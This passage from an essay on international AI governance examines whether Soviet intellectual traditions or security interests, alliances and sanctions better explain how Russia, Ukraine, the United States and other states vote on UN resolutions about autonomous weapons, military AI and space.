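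Russia supports binding rules on some new weapons. In 2008 it and China proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space, and Russia still asks the Assembly every year to support work on it. Both countries may fear an American lead in space weapons, while Russia may oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons because it is developing them itself. This is a simpler explanation than the cosmists' hopes for space, which would not explain why China co-wrote the treaty.

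### Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine and Russia are the best pair for testing whether Soviet ideas shaped foreign policy, because both inherited Glushkov's cybernetics and Ilyenkov's criticism of it. If that common history did have an influence, it should show in their positions on AI.

The influence of these ideas is hard to find in what states say abroad. Ukraine signed the Council of Europe convention in 2025 and has endorsed the American declaration, while Russia has done neither. Their votes on space are even harder to trace to a tradition. In 2025 the Assembly supported a Russian and Chinese text on openness about activities in space by 173 votes to 3, with Ukraine among the three against. Nothing in Ukrainian philosophy suggests an objection to openness in space, and Ukraine presumably opposed the text because Russia had proposed it.

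Russia and Ukraine are closest on autonomous weapons, where Russia votes against limits and Ukraine has avoided committing itself. Both armies have to fight through jamming, so both have a practical reason to want drones that can finish an attack alone. That need could explain the similarity without shared ideas. How much the two states agree on an issue depends on whether their military needs coincide and whether their alliances differ.

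Ukraine's signature on a human rights treaty may partly reflect a shift from its Soviet inheritance to European liberalism, since many Ukrainians want to live under European law for its own sake. But if that explanation is right, the Soviet inheritance no longer guides the state. The shift also doesn't explain why Ukraine did not support the 2024 weapons resolution, which most European governments supported.

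### The American vote

The United States shows that a state can reach Russia's position without Russia's traditions. In 2023 its delegate told the UN General Assembly committee, much as Russia had, that Geneva was the right forum and that it was too early to negotiate a binding agreement. Yet the United States voted for the resolution that year and again in 2024. In 2025, under a new president, it voted against.

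The same thing happened with a broader resolution on military AI. The United States supported one in 2024, then joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in opposing its successor a year later. It said the text risked taking an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Between the two votes, the American government changed, and with it the value its diplomats placed on agreeing with their allies, while American philosophy stayed the same.

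In 2023 Russia and the United States held similar views on a treaty but voted in opposite ways, so a vote can reveal more about which countries a state wants to side with than about what it believes.

A third vote in 2025 makes it easier to tell whether states were following their interests or their alliances. The Assembly demanded that people keep control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. Nine states voted against, and six of them have nuclear weapons: Russia, the United States, Britain, France, North Korea and Israel. Britain and France had both supported the resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024. They seem to have objected this time because their own security depends on nuclear weapons.

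### War, Europe and trade

War best explains these states' positions on weapons, and their record on landmines is consistent with this. Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic states had all joined the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. Poland and the Baltic states then decided to leave it, and in November 2025 all five abstained on a resolution supporting it, according to the UN General Assembly committee's record. They had accepted the ban when they felt safer and backed away when Russia threatened them, as would be expected if their positions were based on interests. The same five states abstained in a 2024 vote on autonomous weapons.

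Russia's position has been steadier. It was already blocking formal talks on autonomous weapons in 2018, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the heaviest sanctions, so neither can have been the original cause. Either ideas or interests could explain this consistency, since Russia was developing such weapons throughout and so had the same interest in blocking talks.

EU membership, or the hope of it, explains other choices. The EU signed the Council of Europe convention on behalf of its members, so Poland did not need to decide for itself. Ukraine and Moldova, which both want to join the EU, signed separately. The EU has much less influence over its members' positions on weapons. In 2024, 22 of the 27 voted for the resolution, while Poland, Romania and the Baltic states abstained.

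Sanctions and trade help explain what Russia asks for in civilian AI. A country that cannot easily buy advanced chips has reason to complain about monopolies and demand wider access to technology. It also gains from moving discussion to the UN, where the states that imposed the sanctions are a minority. But trade does not determine how Russia's partners vote. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan belong to the Eurasian Economic Union with Russia, and both supported the 2024 resolution. All five Central Asian states also sponsored Russia's 2025 text against being the first to place weapons in space, which Ukraine and Poland opposed. They seem free to agree with Russia on one weapon and disagree on another, perhaps because a non-binding vote has few consequences for them.

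Kazakhstan's support for limits may come from its nuclear history. The Soviet army tested more than 450 nuclear devices near Semipalatinsk, and independent Kazakhstan gave up the warheads it inherited. Its diplomats specialise in disarmament, and in 2025 it also sponsored resolutions on nuclear-free zones in Africa and Latin America. The Soviet past may therefore influence Kazakh foreign policy through the memory of the test site rather than through a theory about machines or humanity.

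### What ideas may still do

The best evidence that Russian ideas influence foreign policy is in what Russia's leaders say. Pomozova and Litvak cite a 2023 speech in which Putin said that traditional culture should regulate technological progress, and named Tolstoy, Dostoevsky, Chekhov and the Soviet science fiction writers Belyaev and Yefremov. He responded to calls for a moratorium on advanced AI by saying that nobody can prohibit technological development. Tolstoy's writing offers more support for restraint than for that conclusion.

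Some Russian scholars, including Mikhailovsky and Seredkina, want ideas to have more influence on what states say abroad. Pomozova and Litvak propose "ethical coalitions" of states with similar values, and think Russia could lead one even though it is far behind the United States and China in AI. They concede that Russia's rules have mostly reacted to other countries' rules. They also write that no binding treaty on AI exists or is being negotiated, overlooking the convention the Council of Europe had opened for signature seven months earlier.

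The November 2026 vote was an early test of such a coalition, and the reasons its members gave had little to do with shared ethics. Cuba wanted developing countries to have a real part in creating AI and making the rules for it. Mexico supported the draft but asked governments to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Even within BRICS, agreement on civilian AI has not extended to weapons. Brazil hosted the summit that issued the 2025 statement, but a year later its ambassador asked in Geneva for the negotiations that Russia opposed.
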